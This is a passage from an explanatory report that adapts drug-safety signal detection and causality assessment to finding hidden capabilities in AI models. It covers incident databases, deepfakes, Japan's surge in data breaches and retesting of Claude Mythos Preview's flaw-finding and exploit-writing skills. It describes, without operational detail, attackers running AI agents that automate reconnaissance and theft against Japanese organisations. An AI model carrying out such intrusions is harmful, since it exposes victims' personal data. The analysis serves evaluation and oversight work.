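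A larger database would help with the small numbers but not with the choice of comparison group. EMA's guideline assumes that the other products are diverse and that most have no connection with the effect. A drug database contains thousands of medicines that work in different ways, while the leading AI models are few and have similar abilities. If one chatbot accounts for half of all reports, its expected count for any ability is half of all the reports about that ability. The observed count can then never be more than twice the expected, even if no other model has the ability. Under the simple prior, EB05 could never reach 2. The PRR avoids this ceiling because its comparison group leaves out that chatbot.

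A signal can also disappear because every model gains the same ability at once. Suppose M still has 20 photo-location reports out of 1,000, but other models have improved too, and the database now contains 400 such reports out of 20,000. The expected count for M is then 20, and its PRR is exactly 1. M's 20 reports no longer produce a signal, even though the threat to privacy has grown. The same thing would have happened with the historical ciphers of autumn 2026, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were solving them within weeks of each other.

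Comparing each period with an earlier one would catch this. If photo location made up 100 of 20,000 reports last year and 400 of 20,000 this year, its share has quadrupled. But an analyst could not tell from that increase alone whether the models had improved or more people had started trying the trick, so publicity is especially likely to distort comparisons over time.

Including products that could not have caused the event can inflate the PRR, as when oral medicines are counted in the comparison for a reaction at an injection site. Similarly, a text-only model can't work out where a photograph was taken. If 9,000 of the 19,000 reports about other models concern text-only ones, excluding them lowers M's PRR from 4.75 to (20/1,000) / (80/10,000), or 2.5. Developers could improve on this by using their own usage records. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* explains that the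 gamma-Poisson shrinker can take its expected counts from actual exposure when that has been measured.

### Versions that don't last

A medicine can stay on the market almost unchanged for decades, but a chatbot may have several versions in a year. Suppose M's 1,000 reports are spread evenly over ten versions, and each version has two photo-location reports where 0.5 would be expected. None reaches three such reports, and the lower limit of the IC is −1.3 for each, so an analyst who studied the versions separately would find no signal.

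Combining the versions restores the signal but can hide which version it came from. If all 20 reports concerned the newest version, that version alone would have an IC of 4.4, while the IC for M as a whole would still be 1.9. It therefore makes sense to analyse both the whole model family and each version, although this means more comparisons and more false alarms.

A more basic difficulty is that reports take time to accumulate, even if regulators run the calculations every month. In EMA's validation study, the PRR's average lead over other methods was 2.45 years, which is longer than many AI models remain in use. One advantage for AI is that most models are used only for a short time, and the share of correct flags tends to be higher early in a product's life, according to EMA's guideline.

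### Abilities without an agreed name

EMA considers a scheme for classifying products and effects a precondition for automatic screening, but there is no agreed dictionary of AI capabilities. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, and Sidhu and colleagues found that none had been applied to the whole database. The main schemes classify incidents by what went wrong or by the resulting harm, so, like the reporting forms, they have no obvious category for a harmless new ability.

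The effect of inconsistent labels depends on whether the inconsistency is random. If half of all photo-location reports, chosen at random, are filed under "privacy breach", M has 10 of the 50 that remain. The expected count is 2.5, so the ratio is still 4, but the interval is wider. If M's developer files its reports under "privacy breach" and everyone else uses "photo location", M's observed count is zero and the signal disappears. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* warns that classifying incidents by hand can introduce such biases.

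The level of detail also has to be right. "Image analysis" would mix photo location with thousands of ordinary requests, while "names the street of a house from its front door" might collect one report a year. For drugs, the second-finest level of MedDRA has worked well. EMA also suggests merging two terms if someone reporting a single case could reasonably be unsure which to choose. By that test, "finds an address from a photo" and "identifies a street from a photo" should probably count as one ability.

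Any fixed list of categories will go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technologies that existed before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But constantly revising the list would prevent analysts from comparing this year's counts with last year's.

Alternatively, software can group reports by meaning, without anyone having to name the ability in advance. It turns the text of each report into a set of numbers, so that reports with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then looks for clusters. Analysts can count how many reports in each cluster concern each model and calculate an IC as if the cluster were a dictionary term.

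Researchers have tried something similar with surgical implants. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* extracted topics from the text of reports about pelvic mesh and tested whether they mentioned pain disproportionately often compared with reports about mesh for hernias and other uses. To test the effect of classification errors, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets with plausible labeling mistakes. Every dataset still produced a signal, though the date varied. A method based on the IC detected it earlier than in the original data in 41.8% of the simulations, and the PRR did so in 28.6%. This suggests that a clustering system for AI reports could tolerate some mistakes, at least for an effect as common and easy to describe as pain.

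Clustering can also produce false alarms. If an algorithm picks out a group of January's reports because it stands out, the group will look unusual when an analyst tests it on those same reports. A fairer test would define the cluster using January's reports and then count the February reports that fall into it. Viral posts would also cause false alarms, because reports of a copied prompt would form a tight cluster.

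Clustering can do little with the first report of an ability, because there are no similar reports to group it with. William McBride's letter about thalidomide mattered because a doctor recognised how strange the malformations were. A developer would similarly need someone knowledgeable to read the reports that fit no group.

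## What incident databases can and cannot show

Disproportionality analysis of an incident database can't show whether a danger is growing or which of two products is riskier, because it doesn't account for how much people use each product.

### Three factors in one count

The number of reports depends on three factors multiplied together:

reports = amount of use × risk per use × share of events reported

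The first factor is exposure, or how much people use a product. Dividing the number of events by exposure gives a rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that nobody can tell from a rising count which of the three factors has risen.

Suppose people use a model in 200 million sessions a month, one session in a million leads to a certain harm, and victims report 5% of cases. The database gains 10 reports a month. If it gains 40 the next month, usage, the risk per session or the reporting rate may have quadrupled, or all three may have risen by 59%. The model may also have become safer, because a tenfold increase in usage combined with a 60% fall in the risk per session would also produce 40 reports.

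The same formula applies to a latent capability if "risk per use" means the chance that a session reveals the capability, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Dividing incident reports by the number of sessions gives the risk per session multiplied by the share of incidents that are reported. An analyst who doesn't know that share can't calculate the risk, and the share may be very small, as it is for drug reactions. If it stays the same, it cancels out when the analyst compares two months. But if publicity raised it from 5% to 20%, reports per session would quadruple even if the risk had not changed.

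### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical AI already has an official reporting system. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 of these reports from 2010 to 2023.

That is a little over one report per device, but the reports were very unevenly spread. Babic and colleagues calculate that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product code, a category that can include several devices, because the four most common codes cover only 776 reports, or 82%. By either measure, a few products account for most of the reports. A system that identifies microbes had 319, and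 a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275.

These two products may be unreliable, hospitals and patients may use them far more than the others, or their manufacturers may be unusually conscientious about reporting. Babic and colleagues could not tell which, because the FDA's database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

Missing details made the individual reports harder to interpret. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Reports about medical devices in general also usually lack a location, but only 22% lack a date and 13% lack the reporter's occupation. Location matters for AI because a system can work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

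The official categories could also mislead. The database contained two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. Each user's spouse had told the company about the death, and according to each report, the device was not responsible or nothing suggested that it was. In another case, a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed this as an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

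A small number of reports can describe a serious problem. A system for monitoring patients' hearts remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from two reports, but they show that the failure can happen and that the manufacturer should look for its cause. Incident databases are much better for identifying failures like this than for measuring risk.

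Some faults never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have the disease. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, since an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. A gradual improvement in an AI model could go unreported for the same reason.

The reports do contain some information about which devices have problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found reports for only 36. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of those 36 (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%). Heavier use may explain part of this gap, since it gives people more chances to notice a fault and more reasons to report one. Lin and colleagues also counted only 489 reports and one death,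 although they searched the same FDA database for the same kind of product. The choice of devices and dates and the method of matching reports to devices can evidently change the total a great deal.

### Checking news stories against mandatory reports

The main public incident databases for general-purpose AI rely heavily on news stories. Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check such a database against a more complete record, because California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to declare the miles driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars.

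The incident database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

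Abraham and colleagues then tested whether the news-based record could support a coarser judgement. During the COVID-19 pandemic, case counts were unreliable, so governments often based decisions on broad phases of the epidemic instead. The researchers propose six phases for a type of AI incident.

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, though some may have gone unnoticed |
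| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then, at a very low rate per use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases are growing faster than use, and nobody has effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate per use has settled at a high level, and controls have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Cases are few and mild because the controls work |

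A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for example if a safeguard stops working. Monitoring may be enough during the first two phases, but either of the "unmitigated" phases after them would justify an immediate investigation.

The researchers applied the same rules to both records, using the level of incidents and the recent trend to assign each month a phase. The two records agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the agreement that was possible beyond chance:

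κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The phases matched in 13 of 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

This was a harsh test because the incident database had no incidents in 46 of those months, which the rules automatically place in the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the two records could never match in those 46 months. They would also differ somewhat even if journalists covered everything, because the incident database includes events outside California and software faults that caused no collision. Still, anyone who had used the news-based count to judge whether California's collisions were increasing would have learned almost nothing.

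The two records can move in opposite directions. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in California then fell to almost zero, but the incident database's figures rose slightly over the next six months because the story attracted so much coverage.

The researchers used the mileage figures to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the incident database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat while the rate fell, which suggests that safety improved but the increase in driving kept the count from falling. The evidence is weak, because chance could easily explain the fall in the rate (p = 0.27) and the incidents came from several states while the miles came only from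 California.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. They identified three turning points in California by reading the reports instead of counting them: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The reports contained this information, but the researchers already knew the industry's history, so a panel trying to spot such changes as they happened would have a harder job.

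### Deepfakes and a doubtful measure of use

Deepfakes are fabricated images, recordings or videos, often of real people. No authority requires anyone to report them, and nobody knows how many people make. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tried to adjust for both exposure and publicity. In outline, their model is

ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + b × media attention

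where a and b are constants estimated from the data. Media attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". The researchers then looked for lasting changes in the gap between the observed and expected numbers of incidents.

The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The algorithm found this shift by searching the whole series at once, including the surge. An analyst working in March 2022 would have had none of the later data, so the early shift is not evidence that the method would have given a year's warning.

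The early break also depends on how the researchers measured exposure. They counted the stars that eight popular deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can star projects they like. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. But people can star a tool they never use, or use one without starring it, and many deepfake makers use commercial apps that aren't on GitHub.

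Giving old stars less weight could by itself create a break in the incident rate. Suppose a set of tools has 40,000 stars and gains none for two years. The measure of exposure falls to 20,000, so the same number of incidents gives twice the rate, even if just as many people still use the tools.

Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But both appeared in 2023, more than a year after the break, so they can't have caused it.

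The researchers repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months and still found a lasting shift from rare to routine incidents. This makes the shift more convincing, but every version used stars, so the check can't show whether stars follow actual use. The estimated effect of media attention was also uncertain (p = 0.12). The researchers caution that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the true risk. It seems safe to conclude that deepfake incidents stopped being rare in the early 2020s, but not that the change came in March 2022.

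### Japan's surge in data breaches

Reports that governments collect for other purposes may reveal harm from AI that AI incident databases have missed. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes a surge in reports of unauthorised access, with 830 in the first 16 days of October 2026. The commission's table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, gives the monthly figures.

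| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily average in October was about five times September's and nine times April's. The number of Japanese companies with computer systems to attack can't have grown nearly that much, so it doesn't explain the rise. Because reporting is compulsory, the share of known breaches that companies report should also be steadier than in a voluntary system.

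However, one attack can produce several reports. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same breach. An attack on one supplier can also affect many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one marketing service, KARTE, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

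Companies may also have started looking harder. On 9 October the government asked them to check their access logs and contractors (林, 2026, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起*). Some probably found intrusions from earlier months, which would count as October reports. But this can't be the whole explanation, because reports had been rising since July and the government made its request in response to that rise. Breach reports also rose in South Korea, where the 2026 count was more than double the previous year's total by late November (유, 2026, *올해 개인정보 유출신고, 작년 건수 2배 넘어*).

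### What would tie the rise to AI

The commission's figures don't show whether attackers used AI, and *Double Trouble* describes AI's role in many of the breaches as suspected. Kazuhiro Nakanishi of the internet company Akamai told the Japanese news site ITmedia that outsiders can't establish whether AI was involved in a particular breach. But he thought it would be unnatural to assume it wasn't, because many attacks seemed to combine several minor weaknesses, which AI does much faster than people.

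Attackers' own computers provide more direct evidence. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) analyses three sets of servers that attackers used against Japanese organisations. The servers held attack tools, target lists and command records. In one case, AI agents ran the whole process. In another, people planned the attack with AI's help. In the third, there were only limited signs that AI had been used to make the tools. The attackers still got in through old systems and faulty settings.

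These findings prove that some attackers used AI, but not that AI caused the surge. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) reports that one of the systems linked 44 AI agents, and that the researchers identified at least 19 organisations that attackers had probed for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. Even if all 16 had been breached and had reported it, they would account for about 2% of the 830 reports.

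A better test would be to investigate random samples of breaches from before and during the surge. At the spring rate, the commission would have received about 90 reports in 16 days. Suppose investigators found traces of AI in 10% of the spring sample and 60% of the October sample. Breaches with traces would have risen from about 9 to about 500, which would be strong evidence that AI had contributed. But breaches without traces would also have risen, from about 81 to about 330. That would mean either that some attackers had hidden their use of AI or that something else, such as better detection, had also raised the count.

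To connect the surge to one model, investigators would need to match an attack with records of that model's use. A developer could search its logs for sessions from shortly before the breach that mention the victim's systems. If attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the only records might be on those computers.

Even a proven connection might not reveal a latent capability. Developers already test their models for hacking skills, so the surge might come from criminals using known abilities more widely.

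### The usage figures developers would need to publish

An analyst needs figures from an AI model's developer to calculate the rate of an event for that model. The total number of users wouldn't be enough, because the right denominator depends on the event.

The invented models M and K have 20 and 10 reports of locating people from photographs. If M has 400 million sessions a month and K has 100 million, M has 0.05 reports per million sessions and K has 0.1, so K looks twice as risky. But if users upload photographs in only 4 million of M's sessions and 5 million of K's, M has 5 reports per million photo sessions and K has 2, so M looks two and a half times as risky. The second comparison is more useful because a model can locate someone from a photograph only if a user uploads one.

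Developers would need to publish at least the following figures each month, for each version of a model.

| Figure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Sessions and active users | To calculate basic rates and to see whether a few people account for most of the use |
| Sessions by type of input and task | To leave out sessions in which the event couldn't happen |
| Sessions by tools available | To measure abilities that depend on web search, running code or other tools |
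| Number of steps and total running time | To avoid counting a six-hour task as equal to a one-line question |
| Sessions by country and by product | To match the reports with use in the same place, including use through other companies' products |

Incident databases would also need to record when the model, its safeguards and the reporting form changed, since a simpler form could raise the number of reports without any change in risk.

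Companies may regard some of these figures as trade secrets. An index of sessions would be enough to track one model over time. If the index rises from 100 to 250 while reports rise from 40 to 60, reports per session have fallen by 40%, and the company hasn't revealed how many sessions it had. Comparing companies would require actual figures and a shared definition of a session.

Use of open-weight models is harder to measure because the developer sees only downloads, and a downloaded copy may go unused or answer millions of requests inside a company. Businesses that run these models for customers could publish usage figures, but those would still leave out private use. Any rate calculated for an open-weight model would therefore need to be given as a wide range.

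## From a signal to a confirmed capability

A signal gives investigators a reason to look more closely. Drug reviewers then ask whether the medicine caused the reaction. Investigators of an AI model ask whether it can do what the reports describe and how much of the success came from the user. Confirming a capability means showing through controlled retesting that the model has it. Drug reviewers can rarely retest this way, so most of their methods are for judging written case histories.

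### Judging whether a drug was responsible

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that found 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused an adverse reaction. Two are in frequent use. In one of them, the WHO-UMC system, a reviewer considers the whole case and picks a grade from "certain" to "unlikely". If the report can't be graded, the reviewer labels it "conditional" while waiting for more information, or "unassessable". The guidelines deliberately leave a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

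The other method is a score that Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) proposed in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. The reviewer answers ten questions and adds up the points, counting any unknown answer as 0. The last column shows the scores for an invented patient who got a rash from a new drug.

| Question | Yes | No | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
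| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | No: +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not tested: 0 |
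| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Not tried: 0 |
| Had the patient reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". This patient scores 6. If the rash came back after a second course of the drug, the score would rise to 8, still "probable". One more point would make it "definite", but this reaction is new, so it cannot get the point for earlier reports. The score is therefore slightly biased against new reactions, the discoveries that matter most in surveillance.

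### Stopping the drug and giving it again

*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) ranks a positive rechallenge (the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again) among the strongest evidence that the drug caused the reaction. It gives less weight to a positive dechallenge (the reaction stops after the patient stops taking the drug), because some illnesses come and go by themselves. If doctors also treated the reaction, the treatment may have stopped it.

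The WHO-UMC system requires a positive rechallenge for the "certain" category, but *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) found evidence of one in only 0.4% of the FDA's 2024 reports (6,228 of about 1.5 million).

Some of these experiments happen by accident. *Correlation versus Causation*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, covered 226 cases of liver and bile-duct reactions. The outcome of a rechallenge was known in 14 cases, mostly because patients had taken the drug again without medical supervision. The problem returned or worsened in 13 of those 14.

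Doctors take a serious risk when they deliberately repeat an exposure. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient who became depressed, with passive suicidal thoughts, while taking a diabetes drug. After the patient recovered, the doctors restarted the drug with weekly psychiatric checks and stopped it again when the symptoms returned. They concede that restarting it was probably avoidable, since a different drug later controlled the diabetes.

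### How often reviewers agree

Before introducing their score, Naranjo and colleagues asked two physicians and four pharmacists to judge 63 suspected reactions. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 38% and 63% of the cases. With the score, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. But Mouton and colleagues report that in two later studies, reviewers agreed no better with the score than without it.

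In one experiment, pairs of reviewers chose the same category in 34 of 48 cases when they used the WHO-UMC system, but in only 22 when they used a flowchart adapted from the Naranjo score. The flowchart's questions were explicit but still required judgement. Pharmacists and clinicians gave different answers to the question of how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event.

Experts seem to agree more after practicing together. In the 2026 study of language models, the three experts missed their target for agreement in a first trial. After they discussed their differences, their agreement (kappa) was 0.64 in a second trial and 0.76 in the main study.

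It is less clear that better case-by-case judgement has protected patients. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* considers better judgement unlikely to have contributed much to the faster withdrawal of drugs that cause deaths. Regulators can usually draw on more than one case anyway. According to its *Clinical assessment*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre judges a series of cases using the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations that includes the strength and consistency of an association.

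### A protocol for retesting a model

Most of what drug reviewers look for in a case history has a counterpart that an AI investigator can test directly.

| Step | Nearest equivalent in medicine | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the reported requests on the same version, with the same settings and tools | Rechallenge | The report was wrong or incomplete |
| Repeat the task on many new examples | Case series | The user got lucky |
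| Remove hints and tools, one at a time and then together | Dechallenge | The user or a tool did the work |
| Use problems whose answers cannot be in the training data | Checking for other causes | The model remembered the answer |
| Include problems where the right answer is "nothing here" | Placebo | The model always says yes |
| Run earlier and rival models | Checking whether similar drugs cause the reaction | The ability is older or more widespread |
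| Give the task to a person with a search engine | Comparing observed cases with the number expected anyway | The model adds little |

Take the designer's report about Heron 2, the invented knitting model, which tried only eight scarves without a hint, too few to measure its success rate. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

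independent attempts. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a rate near 50%, that is 96. Before starting, the developer should also decide what counts as success, and ask a knitter who doesn't know which model wrote the instructions to judge them.

Repeating the same few scarves is less informative than trying new ones. If the developer tries each scarf m times, and results for the same scarf have correlation ρ, then n total attempts provide only as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 50 scarves, four tries each and a correlation of 0.5, 200 attempts are equivalent to 80 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for showing whether the model succeeds on a given scarf reliably or only sometimes.

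Suppose Heron 2 succeeds on 60 of 100 new scarves with no hints and no web search, and on 85 with both the name of the stitch and web search. It succeeds on 83 with only web search and on 84 with only the name. Either aid alone gives almost the full benefit, because the model can look up the stitch when nobody names it. Removing one aid at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters, so the protocol also removes them together.

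To rule out memorisation, the developer can search the training data for the patterns, but an outsider usually has to create new problems. Anthropic's security researchers instead had Claude Mythos Preview look for software flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised the answers (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Each flaw works as a test only until someone publishes it, because later models may train on the published account.

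Testing earlier models helps show when the ability appeared. If Heron 1 succeeds on 40 of the same 100 scarves, the 20-point gap between the models has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 34, treating the two sets of results as independent. Heron 2 is better at the task, but Heron 1 already had the ability. The comparison with people depends on whom the developer chooses. An experienced knitter might manage 95 scarves, while a beginner with a search engine might manage five. For a dangerous ability, the beginner is often the more relevant comparison.

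### What makes retesting harder

A developer can run a model thousands of times without making anyone ill, but the test requires access to the right version, and companies retire or restrict versions. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that customers lost access to Mythos after a US government directive suspended its use by non-US nationals. Unless someone has kept the version named in a report and can run it, the only accurate category for that report is "unassessable".

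Even versions of a model with the same name can differ. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, while others had used the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to customers in April. The early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities.

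A model's outputs can also vary when the question and settings stay the same. In the 2026 study of drug reports, the researchers set the models' randomness to zero and asked each question five times. The models still sometimes changed their answers, and agreement between repeated runs (kappa) ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that a report was false.

An agent is a model working inside software that gives it tools, divides up its task and may call on other models. When an agent succeeds, the investigator has to work out how much of the ability belongs to the model. The investigator can test this by keeping the software and swapping in another model, or by moving the same model to simpler software. If the investigator also fine-tunes the model, the fine-tuning may have created the ability rather than elicited it.

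### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was good at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Critics replied that models already on sale could find the same flaws. If the critics were right, restricting the new model would achieve less than Anthropic hoped, and many people had overlooked an ability of those models.

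Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model could run the program to test whether a suspected flaw was real. Each run focused on a different file, starting with those that Claude had rated most promising. About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. These numbers don't give a success rate for finding the old flaw, because most runs focused on other files.

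An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security tested whether released models could find the same flaws. All three companies sell security products and can gain from showing that customers need more than access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic gains when its model looks exceptional.

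*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how Fort, AISLE's founder, tested eight models, most of them small. He used a flaw in OpenBSD and a simpler one in FreeBSD, a related operating system. For each flaw, he gave the models only the function, or short section of code, that contained it, along with some context. For the OpenBSD flaw, his request also included a hint about the kind of arithmetic involved.

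Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models on whole files and then on single functions, though it is sometimes described as a test on whole codebases. It ran five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but had each model divide the file into pieces and examine them separately. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, put files through a scanner that first has a model write a briefing on each file and later has it review its own findings sceptically.

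| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 model found it all, 1 found part |
| Semgrep, files | One whole file | 0 of 40 runs complete, 2 partly right | 0 of 40 runs complete, 1 partly right |
| Semgrep, functions | One function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly right in all 16 runs | Opus 4.6 complete in 1 of 8 runs, partly right in 7 |
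| Vidoc Security | One file, in pieces | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found it in all 6 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |
| Fort, follow-up | One file, through the scanner | 13 of 18 runs, across 6 models | No result reported |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how the companies scored answers. For full marks on FreeBSD, Semgrep required a detail about the size of the error. No model included that detail, even when given only the flawed function. Fort would have counted many of the same answers as successes.

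A control test makes Fort's first result look less impressive. After a reader suggested trying the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Three models flagged both versions every time, so their verdicts alone did not distinguish flawed code from repaired code, although they had described the original flaw fairly well. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right in all six of its runs. Fort later referred to AISLE's "toy experiments" with tiny models in a discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

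In Semgrep's test, models usually failed to find the flaw when simply asked to search the right file, but they may still have had the ability to find it. A model that fails all eight attempts could still have a success rate as high as 31%, by the exact formula for zero events. Even with a 5% success rate, a model would have a 99% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 tries.

Together, the Vidoc and Semgrep results are fairly good evidence that Opus 4.6 had an unelicited ability to find the OpenBSD flaw. The model missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's. If the two methods were equally good, all three successes would come from Vidoc's runs less than 1% of the time. Opus 4.6 also did far better in Semgrep's function test, where it had less code to read. However, Vidoc judged its own results and didn't report how many false alarms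 came from the other pieces of the file. Flaw-finding in general was not latent in Opus 4.6, since Anthropic had written a month before the announcement that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

The follow-up shows that an investigator who tests a model without the software around it can badly underestimate what someone could do with it. In the first test, GPT-OSS-20b, a smaller open-weight model, raised a false alarm on the repaired code every time. Inside the scanner, it raised no false alarms about that flaw in three runs, and still found the original flaw in two out of three.

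In all these tests, the testers knew from hindsight which file to choose. Fort argues that this matters less when a model is cheap enough to run on every file, and he tried it on the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. The scanner produced hundreds of candidates. He reviewed the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. So a cheap released model could help find new flaws without being told where to look, but people and stronger coding assistants still had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. Fort also scanned OpenBSD, but he doesn't report finding the 27-year-old flaw.

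None of the three companies showed that released models could match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Fort asked models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not test whether their plans worked. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes it as a step up from earlier models.

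Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. A count of flaws, like a count of incidents, depends on exposure, which here means how much people search. To separate the model's skill from the extra searching, a tester could give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same code, software and budget. Reviewers who didn't know which model had produced each finding could then count the real flaws and the false alarms.

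## Active surveillance: searching usage data and retesting released models

The investigation of Claude Mythos Preview began with public claims. Active surveillance means searching for effects in usage data or through repeated tests, without waiting for a claim or report. It can therefore reveal effects that users didn't recognise or chose not to disclose.

### Sentinel and required follow-up studies

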